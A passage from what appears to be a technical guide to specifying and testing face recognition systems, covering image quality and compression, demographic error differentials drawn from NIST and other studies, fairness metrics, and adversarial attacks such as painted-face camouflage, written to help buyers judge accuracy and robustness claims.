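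The file format matters as much as the size. At 512 bytes and an FMR of 1 in 10,000, the share of mated pairs missed was between 28 and 98 percent with JPEG and three newer formats, 6.0 percent with WebP, 2.9 percent with JPEG-AI and 1.8 percent with the researchers' own format. On less controlled photographs, it was 24.3 percent with WebP and 6.9 percent with their own format. At 1,024 bytes, common measures of how closely the compressed picture resembled the original predicted the error rate poorly, so a limit on visual quality cannot replace a recognition test.

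In NIST's *Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE)*, Grother, Ngan and Hom (2025) conclude that software can verify faces with very high accuracy from small image files in open standard formats. But in slides from a NIST talk, Grother warns that human reviewers will probably do worse with such images, and that detecting an attack is impossible after compression.

### How poor images cause false matches

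Poor images can cause false matches as well as misses. A network produces a vector for any input, even one that contains almost no information about the person. When the details that distinguish people are gone, the vector may mostly reflect the blur, the shadow or the angle of the head, so images of two strangers with the same defect can score as alike. *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low Resolution Face Recognition and Quality* (2023) also notes that heavily distorted faces of different people become hard to tell apart.

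This would explain the false matches in Grother's earlier examples of a tiny face and a turned head. He advises keeping unusual images out of the network.

Other experiments found the opposite. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) used artificial faces and varied contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose and resolution one at a time. Each search compared an altered face with a gallery of 167, at a fixed threshold. Misses rose as the images got worse, most of all with blur and low resolution. False positives were most common near the original quality and became rarer as the images got worse, although low contrast and excessive brightness could produce many. In the study of rank-one matches, false alerts at the original threshold also fell to about zero.

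One likely reason for the disagreement is that these two studies altered only the probe. A blurred probe and a sharp gallery photograph do not share a defect that could make strangers look alike. The results may differ when both images are poor, for example when police search one security recording for a face from another. Cuellar and colleagues also used a tiny gallery, and each mated probe was an edited copy of the gallery picture, so the test left out the ordinary differences between two photographs of the same person.

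Studies also differ in how they count false positives. Tian and colleagues count a false positive whenever a stranger scores higher than the right person, even if both scores are low. Blur can therefore raise their false positive rate even when fewer strangers reach a fixed threshold.

A threshold set on good images can therefore produce too many false matches or too many misses on poor ones. The owner should measure the FMR separately for each condition in the envelope, including pairs in which both images have the same defect, and set the threshold for the condition with the highest FMR. If that threshold causes too many misses, the owner can narrow the envelope.

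### Quality checks and missing faces

Many systems check an image before comparing it and reject it if it is too dark, too blurred or badly posed. Biometric Update's *Rank One stands out in NIST test of image quality assessment* describes a NIST benchmark of software that gives each image a quality score. Yang, Grother and colleagues (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, tested whether software can detect specific defects, such as a turned head or an uneven background, and found that all the algorithms had some success. At a gate, a check for specific defects is more useful than a quality score, because the gate can show the traveller what to correct.

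The quality check is part of the system, because it changes the error rates. Suppose 10,000 genuine travellers use a gate and the algorithm misses 200 of them, an FNMR of 2 percent. The owner adds a check that rejects the worst 500 images, which include 140 of the misses. The algorithm now misses 60 of 9,500 travellers, and the FNMR falls to 0.6 percent. But the gate stays closed for 560 people instead of 200. If FTA is the rate of failures to acquire, including rejected images, then

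share of genuine users turned away = FTA + (1 − FTA) × FNMR.

In this example, the rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0063, or 5.6 percent. The check may still be worthwhile, because it can also stop false matches and most travellers can try again. If 450 of the 500 pass on a second attempt, the gate turns away only about 110 people. There is usually no second attempt with a watchlist camera, so it misses every listed person whose image it rejects.

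Leaving undetected faces out of a test similarly makes the system look more accurate than it is, and the effect is largest in the worst conditions. In this invented test, 1,000 enrolled people walk past a camera at each light level.

| Light | Faces detected | Missed among those detected | FNMR | Not recognised, of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Dim | 900 | 27 | 3.0% | 12.7% |
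| Dark | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 70.6% |

The system's FNMR is lower in the dark than in dim light because the detector finds only the few faces that happen to be well lit. The last column shows that the system fails to recognise most people in the dark. A tester should report both figures and the number of undetected faces.

Some of the studies above keep these failures in the results. The study of covered faces gave every pair in which its software failed a score of −1, the lowest possible. It reported no such pairs for uncovered faces, 9 for masks, 48 for sunglasses and 1,155 for the most difficult collection of masked faces. Cuellar and colleagues made their software process an image even when it detected no face. This sends the network images that a deployed system might reject, so it may give more errors than the system would make in use.

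### Do artificial defects predict real cameras?

Artificial changes are precise, inexpensive and easy to repeat, but they may leave out part of what a real camera does. For example, shrinking a portrait on a computer may not add the noise, blur and compression that a distant camera adds to a small face. Real sunglasses lowered similarity scores more than those Tian and colleagues' app added, possibly because of strong reflections.

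Some edits change more than the tester intends. The software that Cuellar and colleagues used to rotate heads altered the faces slightly even when set to zero rotation, so they had to shift the pose curve to compensate.

Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of image directly in *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*. They trained versions of a small network on ordinary photographs and on artificially shrunken ones, then tested each version on shrunken photographs and on TinyFace, a collection of faces that were small when the camera captured them. For TinyFace, the table gives the share of searches that ranked the right person first, for each of two ways of aligning the face.

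| Training photographs | Accuracy on artificially shrunken faces | TinyFace, first alignment | TinyFace, second alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9% | 59.7% | 54.5% |
| Shrunk to 56 pixels | 80.3% | 61.4% | 56.1% |
| Shrunk to 28 pixels | 80.7% | 57.2% | 55.7% |

The version that did best on artificially shrunken faces did worst on real low-resolution faces with the first alignment, below even the version trained on ordinary photographs. With the other alignment it ranked second, so the reversal depends partly on alignment. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the artificial images, which lack the blur, noise and compression of real ones. A buyer who tested these versions only on artificial images would have missed the best one for real images under either alignment.

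Artificial changes still help show which conditions matter and roughly where errors begin to rise. To confirm a limit, the tester can photograph volunteers with the intended camera, changing one lamp or distance at a time. A few hundred volunteers are enough to detect a large rise in misses, but showing that a false match rate is very low requires much larger collections of comparable images.

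## Error rates by sex, age and origin

A tester measures a demographic differential by comparing error rates across groups of people, using the same threshold and type of photograph for every group. This differs from a controlled image test, which uses different photographs of the same people. A specification that limits error rates for every group needs evidence from the group comparison.

### Why misses and false matches differ between groups

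Groups differ in their miss rates largely because of photography. In NIST's examples, a camera underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin, or nobody adjusts it for very tall or very short people, so their heads appear tilted. Either fault lowers the score between two photographs of the same person. The owner can often correct either fault with better lighting or an adjustable camera.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, found that the groups with the highest miss rates changed with the type of photograph. On US mugshots, which police take using a standard set-up, miss rates were lowest for white and African American people and higher for Asian people and American Indians. On border photographs, which often fall short of image standards, miss rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people.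 The mugshots were labelled by race and the border photographs only by country of birth, so the groups do not match exactly, but the researchers attribute the change to image quality.

False match rates differ between groups even when every photograph is excellent. An algorithm may give higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group than to pairs from another, so more pairs from the first group reach a fixed threshold. A small shift in scores can greatly change the false match rate. Suppose the scores of strangers in group A follow a bell curve, and the threshold is four standard deviations above their average. About 1 comparison in 32,000 is then a false match. If group B's scores follow the same curve shifted up by half a standard deviation, the rate is about 1 in 4,300, or seven times as high. If the shift is a full standard deviation, the rate is about 1 in 740, or 43 times as high.

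Misses are less sensitive to such shifts, because the threshold is usually closer to the average score of mated pairs. If scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is two standard deviations below that average, the FNMR is 2.3 percent. Lowering the scores by half a standard deviation raises it to 6.7 percent, about three times as high. Real scores do not follow a bell curve exactly, but this lower sensitivity helps to explain why the gaps between groups are usually much larger for false matches than for misses.

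Scores for a group may shift because the training data included few faces from that group. Grother and colleagues found high false positive rates for East Asian faces in most algorithms but low rates in some algorithms developed in China, whose developers probably had more East Asian faces to train on. Grother also shows low rates for Chinese faces in an algorithm that the Chinese company Cloudwalk submitted in December 2020. This explanation is an inference, because NIST does not see the training data. NIST also points out that developers do not train their networks to equalise false positives between groups.

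### NIST's results since 2019

The 2019 study is still the broadest comparison of demographic groups. Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were US mugshots and pictures from visa applications, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings. For the sets without race labels, the researchers used country of birth in place of race, choosing 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

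False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for those born in Eastern Europe. On mugshots, they were most common for American Indians. Women had more false positives than men, though the difference was smaller than that between races. Children and the elderly had more false positives than middle-aged adults.

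Grother and colleagues also pointed out that the two studies behind much of the public discussion of bias did not measure face recognition errors. Those studies tested software that guesses a person's gender from one photograph, and found that it did poorly on Black women. Face recognition is a different task because it compares two photographs.

They also criticised many academic studies for adjusting the threshold for each group until all groups had the same false positive rate, and then comparing only the misses. For a system that uses one threshold for everyone, this method hides the difference in false positives and gives the wrong miss rates.

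By July 2022, the differences had shrunk, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, but it was hard to say by how much. In its late 2025 summary of demographic effects, NIST says that some developers have addressed the problem but leading algorithms still generally distribute errors unevenly.

NIST's current table of false match rates for one-to-one algorithms covers 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age groups and both sexes. The comparisons use high-quality portraits of two people from the same group, at a threshold that gives an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. The table of misses is broken down only by region of birth, and its comparisons are between airport photographs and high-quality portraits. Its results therefore combine the effects of the algorithm and the airport cameras.

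The FMR for a particular group can be far from the overall FMR. In Grother's example of young men, the FMR reached about 1 in 1,550 for those born in Ghana. For the same algorithm, which Innovatrics submitted in March 2023, it was about 1 in 200 for women aged 20 or under born in Kenya and about 1 in 72 for women over 65 born in Nigeria. The rate for the Nigerian-born women was more than 400 times the overall rate. If one of them used the passport of another chosen at random, she would have a 1.4 percent chance of passing the comparison.

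The false match rate between young men born in Poland and young men born in Ghana was one in a million or less, the bottom of the chart's scale. A test that only paired people from different regions would therefore have missed most of the problem.

### Searches and the make-up of the gallery

NIST measures the same effect in searches. The gallery holds about 728,000 border photographs of about 350,000 adults, and the probes are about 858,000 good-quality photographs from application offices. Only some of the people in the probes are in the gallery. NIST divides them into eight groups by sex and region of birth (East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe).

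For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold so that Eastern European women have an FPIR of 0.2 percent, then applies that threshold to everyone. With one algorithm, the FPIR for East Asian women was about 40 percent, or about 200 times as high. With another, no group's FPIR was more than about 0.6 percent, three times that of Eastern European women. An owner who tested both algorithms only on Eastern European women would measure the same FPIR for each.

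Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the gallery, which holds 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 Eastern European women. False positives between regions are much rarer than those within a region, so an East Asian woman has over three times as many chances of a false match. NIST corrects for this by dividing a group's FPIR by the number of people from that group in the gallery:

implied FMR for group i = FPIR_i / n_i.

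By this approximate formula, the two groups' FMRs differ about 60-fold. The correction can also make a gap larger. In another NIST result, West African women had an FPIR about 19 times that of Eastern European women, although the gallery held only 10,675 West African women. The formula implies that their FMR was about 50 times as high.

An invented example shows how much the gallery can change the result for one algorithm at one threshold. The FMR is 1 in a million between strangers from group A and 10 in a million between strangers from group B. People from different groups never match.

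| Gallery | FPIR for group A | FPIR for group B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 from A, 1,000 from B | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| 5,000 from A, 5,000 from B | 0.5% | 4.9% | 10 |
| 1,000 from A, 9,000 from B | 0.1% | 8.6% | 86 |

The same software's error rates seem almost equal across groups with the first gallery and extremely unequal with the last. NIST therefore warns against applying its FPIR figures to other galleries. If one group is overrepresented on a police force's watchlist, innocent passers-by from that group will trigger more false alerts, even if the algorithm has the same FMR for everyone. A test of a watchlist system should use a gallery with the same mix of people as the real watchlist.

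One-to-one results do not always predict the gaps between groups in search. In the 2019 study, some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. A search compares the probe with many enrolled faces, and the algorithm can use information from those comparisons to adjust the scores.

If a detective's search always returns a fixed number of candidates, the software's FPIR is 100 percent for every group. Whether someone is wrongly identified then depends on the person who reviews the list. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers' accuracy is often poor and varies with the sex and race of both the reviewers and the people in the photographs.

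### From passport photographs to CCTV

NIST's comparisons of false matches mostly use good portraits, but many investigations start with an image from a security camera. Few collections of CCTV images have many people from each group and reliable records of who they are. Zeno Geradts of the Netherlands Forensic Institute therefore used artificial faces in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (November 2026).

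Geradts used an image generator to create 4,991 people, balanced across 18 ancestry groups, both genders and five age bands. Each person had passport photographs, pictures in everyday scenes, degraded CCTV stills and simulated video. Geradts compared the images using seven open-source face recognition systems and a commercial one that forensic laboratories use. For each type of image, the threshold gave an overall FMR of 1 in 1,000, and each person was compared only with strangers of the same ancestry and gender.

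On passport photographs, the groups hardly differed. On CCTV stills and video, the FMR for South Asian, Southeast Asian, Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean faces was two to three times the average, while for European faces it was close to zero. On video, the commercial system's FMR was 2.5 times the average for Indonesian faces, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 3.7. At the same threshold, its FNMR on video was 44 percent.

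The systems largely agreed on which groups had the most false matches. Fifteen of the 18 groups had false match rates on the same side of the average in all seven systems with complete results. The newest system performed best on CCTV stills but had the largest differences between groups on video, so a more accurate system was not necessarily fairer. Image quality explained little of the difference between groups. Correcting for quality, gender, age and features such as glasses reduced the effect of ancestry on strangers' scores only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations.

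The near-equal results on passport photographs seem to conflict with the large gaps NIST found on excellent portraits. One likely reason is that, before the test, Geradts removed people whose passport portraits were too similar to someone else's. This kept the same face from appearing twice, but it also removed many of the pairs most likely to cause false matches on passport photographs. Strangers can look alike, so the result is weak evidence that demographic gaps disappear when photographs are good.

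The differences also affect likelihood ratios (LRs). When Geradts used one conversion from scores to LRs for everyone, the LRs overstated the evidence for Indonesian faces by a factor of about 2 and understated it for Northern European faces by a factor of about 2.6, relative to the average group. This error alone could make evidence presented to a court seem more than five times as strong for one suspect as for another. Cllr, the usual summary of LR quality, does not reveal the error when it is calculated for all groups together.

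#### Checks on real faces

Geradts checked the results on several collections of real photographs, including 65,351 photographs of adults from FairFace. The FairFace photographs have no identity labels, so he could measure only false matches on them. The commercial system's FMR was 2.5 times the median for Indian faces, 2.1 times for Southeast Asian faces and 0.3 times for white faces. Its highest rate was 8.7 times its lowest, compared with 2.8 to 3.6 times for the open-source systems.

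White faces also had by far the fewest false matches on BFW and RFW, two benchmarks with known identities. The table gives averages over six open-source systems. An LR factor above 1 means that the common conversion overstated the evidence for that group, relative to the average group.

| Group | FMR relative to average, BFW | LR factor, BFW | FMR relative to average, RFW | LR factor, RFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
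| Indian | 1.70 | 2.4 | 1.14 | 1.3 |
| Asian | 1.41 | 1.4 | 1.07 | 0.8 |
| Black or African | 0.72 | 1.0 | 1.63 | 1.3 |
| White | 0.17 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.8 |

Indian faces had the most false matches on BFW, and African faces had the most on RFW. A buyer therefore can't assume that the group worst affected in one collection will also be the worst affected at their own site. These gaps were present at the photographs' original quality. Degrading the photographs to CCTV quality changed the gaps little on BFW and increased them only moderately on FairFace and RFW.

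#### How much the image generator mattered

An image generator can create a difference between groups that does not exist among real people. If it makes everyone in a group look alike, a recogniser will confuse them more often. Geradts had to remove 70 percent of the West African candidates as near-duplicates, compared with 26 percent of the Northern European ones. Even after that, groups with more uniform faces tended to have higher false match rates.

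He then gave 1,008 of the same descriptions to a second generator. The differences in LRs between groups were in the same direction but about half as large. The second generator's ranking of the groups matched the ranking from real faces less closely than the first one's did, so its smaller differences are not necessarily closer to the truth. Artificial faces can show which groups to investigate and help to compare systems, but a specification should not take its error rates from them.

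The simulated cameras reproduce only part of the blur, compression and movement in real recordings. Face detection also affected which images the test included. At its default setting, the commercial system found no face in 22 percent of images, mostly small faces from CCTV and video. Leaving these images out would have removed many of those on which the groups differed most.

#### A partial remedy

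Geradts also tested a way of adjusting scores that needs no group labels. The system compares each probe with 600 reference faces of mixed origin and takes the 100 highest scores. If m is their mean and σ their standard deviation, the adjusted score is

s′ = (s − m) / σ.

Suppose two probes each score 0.45 against a suspect, and σ is 0.05 for both. The first has a mean score of 0.25 against its closest reference faces, so its adjusted score is 4. The second resembles many strangers, so its mean is higher, at 0.35, and its adjusted score is 2.

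On artificial video, the FNMR fell from 53 to 30 percent, and the adjustment cut the ratio of the worst group's FMR to the best group's from 33 to 12. The gap between women and men did not shrink on the artificial images. On real faces at CCTV quality, the FMR ratio fell from 3.2–3.9 to 1.8–2.3.

The adjustment also caused some LRs to wrongly favour a match. On real surveillance photographs of 130 people, with LRs calibrated on artificial CCTV images, 4 to 7 percent of non-mated pairs got an LR above 1. A simpler version that uses all 600 reference scores gave such LRs in only 0.5 percent of non-mated pairs. Geradts chose that combination after trying several, so it needs another test on different cameras. A laboratory that adopts either version should validate the LRs again.

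### Language models as face recognisers

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, can also compare faces. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) tested nine open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers showed each model two faces and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to belong to the same person. They excluded one model because it gave only two different answers.

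FaceLLM-8B, the only model trained specifically on faces, was the most accurate. Its equal error rate was 5.1 percent on IJB-C, a benchmark with many images of each person, and 29.5 percent on RFW, which has fewer. The researchers conclude that none of the models is accurate enough for practical face verification. They tested only small models and one wording of the question, so the results may not apply to larger models.

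On IJB-C, white people had the highest equal error rate in five of the eight models, while on RFW, African people had the highest in all eight. But each group's equal error rate comes from a different threshold, so these figures do not show which group would fare worst in a real system, which uses a single threshold. At a shared threshold on RFW, FaceLLM-8B's false match rate ranged from about 13 percent to about 60 percent, depending on the group.

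Ovis1.5, one of the least accurate models, appeared to be the fairest on RFW. Its equal error rate was 49 percent, about the same as guessing, which gives every group similar error rates.

### Two ways to summarise the differences

With 50 groups, a buyer may want a single number that states how unequal the error rates are. NIST publishes two such measures for each algorithm. The first divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. For n groups with error rates e1 to en,

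M = max(e1, …, en) / (e1 × e2 × … × en)^(1/n).

M is the worst group's false match rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, so it is 1 if every group has the same rate. Suppose four groups have false match rates of 1, 2, 4 and 32 in 100,000. The product of these four numbers is 256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so M is 32/4, or 8. Dividing the worst rate by the best would give 32. One group with an unusually low rate affects M less than it affects that ratio, because the geometric mean uses every group's rate.

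The second measure, the **Gini coefficient**, comes from economics, where it describes inequality of income. It uses the differences between all pairs of groups. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, define it as

G = n/(n − 1) × (sum of |ei − ej| over all i and j) / (2 × n² × mean rate).

For the same four rates, the differences between pairs are 1, 3, 31, 2, 30 and 28, which add up to 95. The sum counts each pair twice, so it is 190. The mean rate is 9.75, which gives

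G = 4/3 × 190 / (2 × 16 × 9.75) = 0.81.

A Gini coefficient of 0 means equal rates, and 1 means one group has all the errors. Öztürk and colleagues leave out the factor n/(n − 1), so their formula gives 0.61 for these rates and cannot exceed 0.75 with four groups. A specification that limits the Gini coefficient has to state which formula applies.

The specification also has to define the groups in advance. In an example from Howard and colleagues, three groups have 5, 5 and 10 errors, and G is 0.25. If a tester merges the first two groups, the counts become 10 and 10, and G falls to 0 although the system has not changed.

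NIST describes both measures as mandatory under the ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024 standard, though Öztürk and colleagues note that it does not prescribe a single number for fairness. The specification's author still has to set the limits.

Some measures combine false matches and misses in one score, which can hide the false matches. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate, for example, subtracts a weighted sum of the largest gap in FMR and the largest gap in FNMR from 1. Howard and colleagues calculated it for 126 algorithms from NIST's 2019 study. With equal weights, over 95 percent of the scores were between 0.9 and 1, because the gaps in FMR were too small in absolute terms to affect the score. The gaps in FMR only began to count as much as those in FNMR when their weight exceeded 0.99. A specification should therefore state the gaps in FMR and FNMR separately.

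### How a ratio can mislead

Both measures describe relative differences, so the buyer cannot use them to work out how often errors happen. In this invented example, the specification limits the FMR to 10 in 100,000 for each group.

| System | FMR in four groups (per 100,000) | M | G | Groups within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.32 | 8 | 0.81 | 4 |
| Y | 1, 2, 4, 32 | 8 | 0.81 | 3 |
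| Z | 100, 100, 110, 120 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0 |

X and Y have the same summary measures, although X makes a hundredth as many errors as Y. Z looks the fairest, but its error rate for every group is at least ten times the limit. Howard and colleagues describe an extreme case, a system that declares every pair a non-match. It is useless, but its error rates are equal across groups, with an FMR of 0 percent and an FNMR of 100 percent for everyone.

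Ratios are also unstable when errors are rare. The results for FaceLLM-8B on the ethnic groups in IJB-C show this.

| Overall FMR | Worst group minus best | Worst group divided by best |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 percentage points | 1.6 |
| 1% | 1.2 percentage points | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 percentage points | Infinite |

As the threshold rises, the absolute gap shrinks but the ratio grows. At the strictest threshold, at least one group had almost no false matches, so the ratio divides by a number close to zero. The test had only about 670 to 800 comparisons within each of the three smaller groups, too few to expect even one false match at an FMR of 0.1 percent. The infinite ratio is therefore mainly a result of the small test. A ratio of error rates is informative only if each group has enough comparisons.

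M has the same weakness, because one rate of zero makes the geometric mean zero. The Gini coefficient is undefined only when every group's rate is zero, but it can depend heavily on one or two chance errors.

### The industry's reading and the critics' reading

According to the Security Industry Association (2020), NIST's 2019 study confirmed that face recognition performed far better across demographic groups than had been widely reported, and some people had drawn misleading conclusions from the highly technical report. The evidence supports part of this. Miss rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, the most accurate algorithms made far fewer errors, and much of the earlier criticism relied on studies of gender classification.

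Some people also asked why differences between such small false match rates matter. This is a reasonable question for a border gate, because even at an FMR of 1 in 1,550, the gate would stop more than 99.9 percent of impostors who used the passport of a random person from their own group.

NIST replies that the rates add up in a search. System X in the table above has a false match rate of only 3.2 in a million for its worst group, but its FPIR is about 27 percent with a gallery of 100,000 people from that group. The FPIR is 1 percent with a gallery of the same size from the best group.

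NIST reports that large gaps in false positives occur even with good images. It was responding to critics who called its benchmark images "overly ideal compared to real world conditions". NIST accepts that it has no images with every possible defect, and says that poor images may increase or reduce the gaps, depending on the algorithm. Geradts's checks on real faces partly support both sides, because the gaps were present at the original quality and were somewhat larger on some degraded images. The critics' objection is stronger for misses, which rise with poor photography and can rise more for some groups than for others.

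Suppliers now advertise their results on these tests. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security described its search algorithm as "Top Tier in Fairness" for false positives. A buyer would still need the error rate for each group, because algorithms with different rates could all be in the top tier.

### Writing the requirement

A specification should state an absolute limit for each group, in the general form given earlier, and also require a ratio. For a watchlist, the supplier would report M and G for both FPIR and FNIR.

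The absolute limit should come first because a person's risk depends on the actual error rate. The ratio can improve just because the other groups' rates rise, which doesn't help a traveller from the worst-affected group. If system Y's rates changed from 1, 2, 4 and 32 to 16, 16, 16 and 32 in 100,000, M would fall from 8 to 1.7 even though three groups would be worse off and the fourth no better off. Limits on both errors also exclude a system that achieves equality by rejecting everyone.

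The ratio between groups' error rates is still useful, because a system can meet every limit while one group has nearly all the errors. That group will be the first to exceed the limit if the owner enlarges the gallery or lowers the threshold. A high ratio may also reveal a fault that the supplier can correct, or raise a legal question even when the rates are low. If the specification also limits the ratio, that limit should apply only where each group has produced enough errors to estimate its rate.

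Howard and colleagues suggest a way to choose between systems when accuracy and equality conflict. The buyer discards any algorithm if another is both more accurate and more equal. This left 9 of the 126 algorithms from NIST's study. The most accurate of them had an overall FNMR of 0.22 percent and an inequality score of 0.54. Another was less accurate but more equal, with an FNMR of 0.38 percent and a score of 0.37. A buyer who has set maximum error rates should first remove the algorithms that exceed them for any group, then compare the rest.

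If no algorithm meets the limits at the chosen threshold, the remedy depends on which error is too high. For misses, the owner should first check the lighting and camera height for the group concerned. For false matches, Grother suggests raising the threshold, asking the developer to correct the problem or choosing an algorithm with smaller differences. Setting a separate threshold for each group would require the system to classify people, which brings legal and practical problems. After any of these changes, the owner must remeasure both error rates for every group, because a change that helps one group can push another over its limit.

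## Experiments with deliberate attacks

The tests described so far leave out attackers, who can try many changes to an image and keep the one that works. Such a change can have a far larger effect than a random one.

A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the similarity score depends on n pixel values, each with a weight of w or −w, and each value can change by ε in either direction. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by

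ε × w × √n.

An attacker who knows which weights are negative can choose the direction of every change so that all of them lower the score. The shift is then

ε × w × n.

The attacker's shift is √n times larger, or about 194 times for a colour image of 112 × 112 pixels. If random noise typically moves the score by 0.003, noise of the same strength chosen by the attacker moves it by almost 0.6. Real networks are more complicated, but they respond to very small changes in roughly this way. A change computed to make the system make a mistake is called an adversarial perturbation.

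*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) measured the share of faces that a network identified correctly when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255. The table gives the results.

| Network's training | No attack | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 98.9% | 57.9% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
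| Attacked photographs (up to 8 steps) | 96.2% | 93.4% | 89.4% | 75.5% | 31.5% |

The attack improved its perturbation over seven rounds. Increasing this to 20 rounds lowered the first network's accuracy at 4 steps from 13.6 to 1.7 percent, so a robustness figure depends on how thoroughly the tester searched for a damaging perturbation.

Training on attacked photographs, known as adversarial training, helped a great deal but lowered accuracy on unaltered faces by almost three percentage points. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) describes this trade-off as common. Some developers instead add a separate module that detects or removes perturbations, but these modules tend to work best on the kinds of attack their developers anticipated.

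### What a claim of robustness has to name

A claim that a system resists attacks needs more detail than a claim about ordinary errors:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Impersonating one particular enrolled person |
| Knowledge | The attacker sees whether the system accepts, but not the score or the network |
| Size and place of the change | Glasses that cover at most 5 percent of the image |
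| Number of tries | Five per account |
| Pipeline | The installed camera, detector, alignment, quality check and network, with version numbers |
| Threshold | The one in use, with the FMR it gives in this pipeline |

With these fixed, the requirement has the same form as the one for ordinary errors. For every attack method m in a list A,

success rate of m within k tries, at threshold T ≤ γ, with confidence 1 − δ.

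The requirement does not cover methods outside the list. The number of tries, k, matters because an attack that works 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of working at least once in ten independent tries.

The attacker's knowledge can matter even more. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network and can calculate which changes to an image move the score fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and observe the results, or try a perturbation computed on a different network. Such perturbations often work on the target too.

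*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested whether attacks computed on a public network transfer to the competitors' systems. The organisers gave competitors examples of ten attack methods, then tested with four methods, three of them new to the competitors. The final test had 44,000 dodging attempts and 220,000 impersonation attempts. The new methods matter because a defence can learn to recognise traces of the attacks it trained on without resisting others.

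A buyer cannot look up this kind of robustness in NIST's results. Tremoço and colleagues point out that NIST's evaluation of face analysis software covers fake faces shown to a camera but does not explicitly address adversarial perturbations.

### From printed glasses to painted faces

Early perturbation attacks required the attacker to control the image file. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues demonstrated attacks with printed eyeglass frames, which an attacker could wear in front of a camera. Developers have since replaced the networks used then, so the experiment shows that such attacks are possible but not how often they would work now.

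Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, tested painted faces on ten more recent networks. They searched by computer for stripe or chevron patterns that would stop a network from matching a face to its owner. They had an image generator draw the patterns on photographs of 32 people. They then painted three patterns, one random and two computed, on 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs in five head positions and at two distances.

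The networks' average accuracy on the volunteers was 99.5 percent without paint, 94.9 percent with the random pattern, 82.8 percent with stripes from a restricted range of colours, and 80.2 percent with the most effective chevrons. The computed patterns lowered accuracy more than the random one did, but most photographs still matched. The table compares the results for the chevrons in the simulation and on real faces.

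| Network | Accuracy in simulation | Accuracy on painted faces |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (trained on VGGFace2) | 16.2% | 48.7% |
| IResNet18 | 16.8% | 97.2% |
| IResNet100 | 11.7% | 95.0% |
| TransFace | 49.7% | 90.7% |
| Average of all ten | 26.2% | 80.2% |

Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that the simulation greatly overestimated the attack's effect but generally ranked patterns and networks correctly. The chevron results only partly support this conclusion about the networks. IResNet18 and IResNet100 were among the five weakest networks in the simulation but the two most accurate on painted faces, so a buyer who relied on the simulation alone could have rejected them.

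The test on real faces may underestimate the attack. The researchers took each person's photographs on one day, in good, consistent light, and set the thresholds using that day's unpainted photographs. The paint lowered the scores, but often not below the threshold. With an old gallery photograph or poor light, scores would start closer to the threshold, so the same paint could push more of them below it. Several volunteers reported that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they were painted, which the researchers attribute to a stricter threshold. The experiment measured only dodging, so it does not show whether paint could help someone impersonate another person.

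### A fixed set of attacks

Painting volunteers' faces is slow, and running a new computer search for every product takes a lot of computation. RobFace, Zhang and Sun's fixed set of altered faces, avoids both. It covers eight kinds of change: pixel changes under two kinds of limit, glasses, masks, lighting, lens distortion, age and pose.

To build the glasses test, Zhang and Sun attacked one network and saved about 600,000 altered pairs, ranging from nearly harmless to very damaging. They then selected 2,334 pairs on which five networks' results best matched those of a full search. Across nine networks, the correlation between RobFace and the full search was 0.90 for glasses and up to 0.99 for other changes, such as masks and pose.

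A high correlation means that RobFace ranks networks in much the same order as a full search, but its estimates of the robustness rate can still be wrong. For lighting, the correlation was 0.99 although the two methods gave visibly different rates. RobFace is therefore better suited to comparing products than to showing that an attack's success rate is below a limit. Products also need to be compared separately for each kind of change, because one of the networks most robust to changes in pose was among the least robust to glasses.

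A supplier could also train its network on a published test. Zhang and Sun tried this with a network whose measured robustness to glasses was zero. After training on RobFace, the network scored 98 percent on the same images but 52 percent on a new selection. Some of the improvement was probably real, because training on attacked images increases robustness. But the new images came from the same pool of candidates, so the 52 percent may overstate the network's robustness to glasses of a different design. A buyer should test with images the supplier has not seen.

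### Guarantees against small changes

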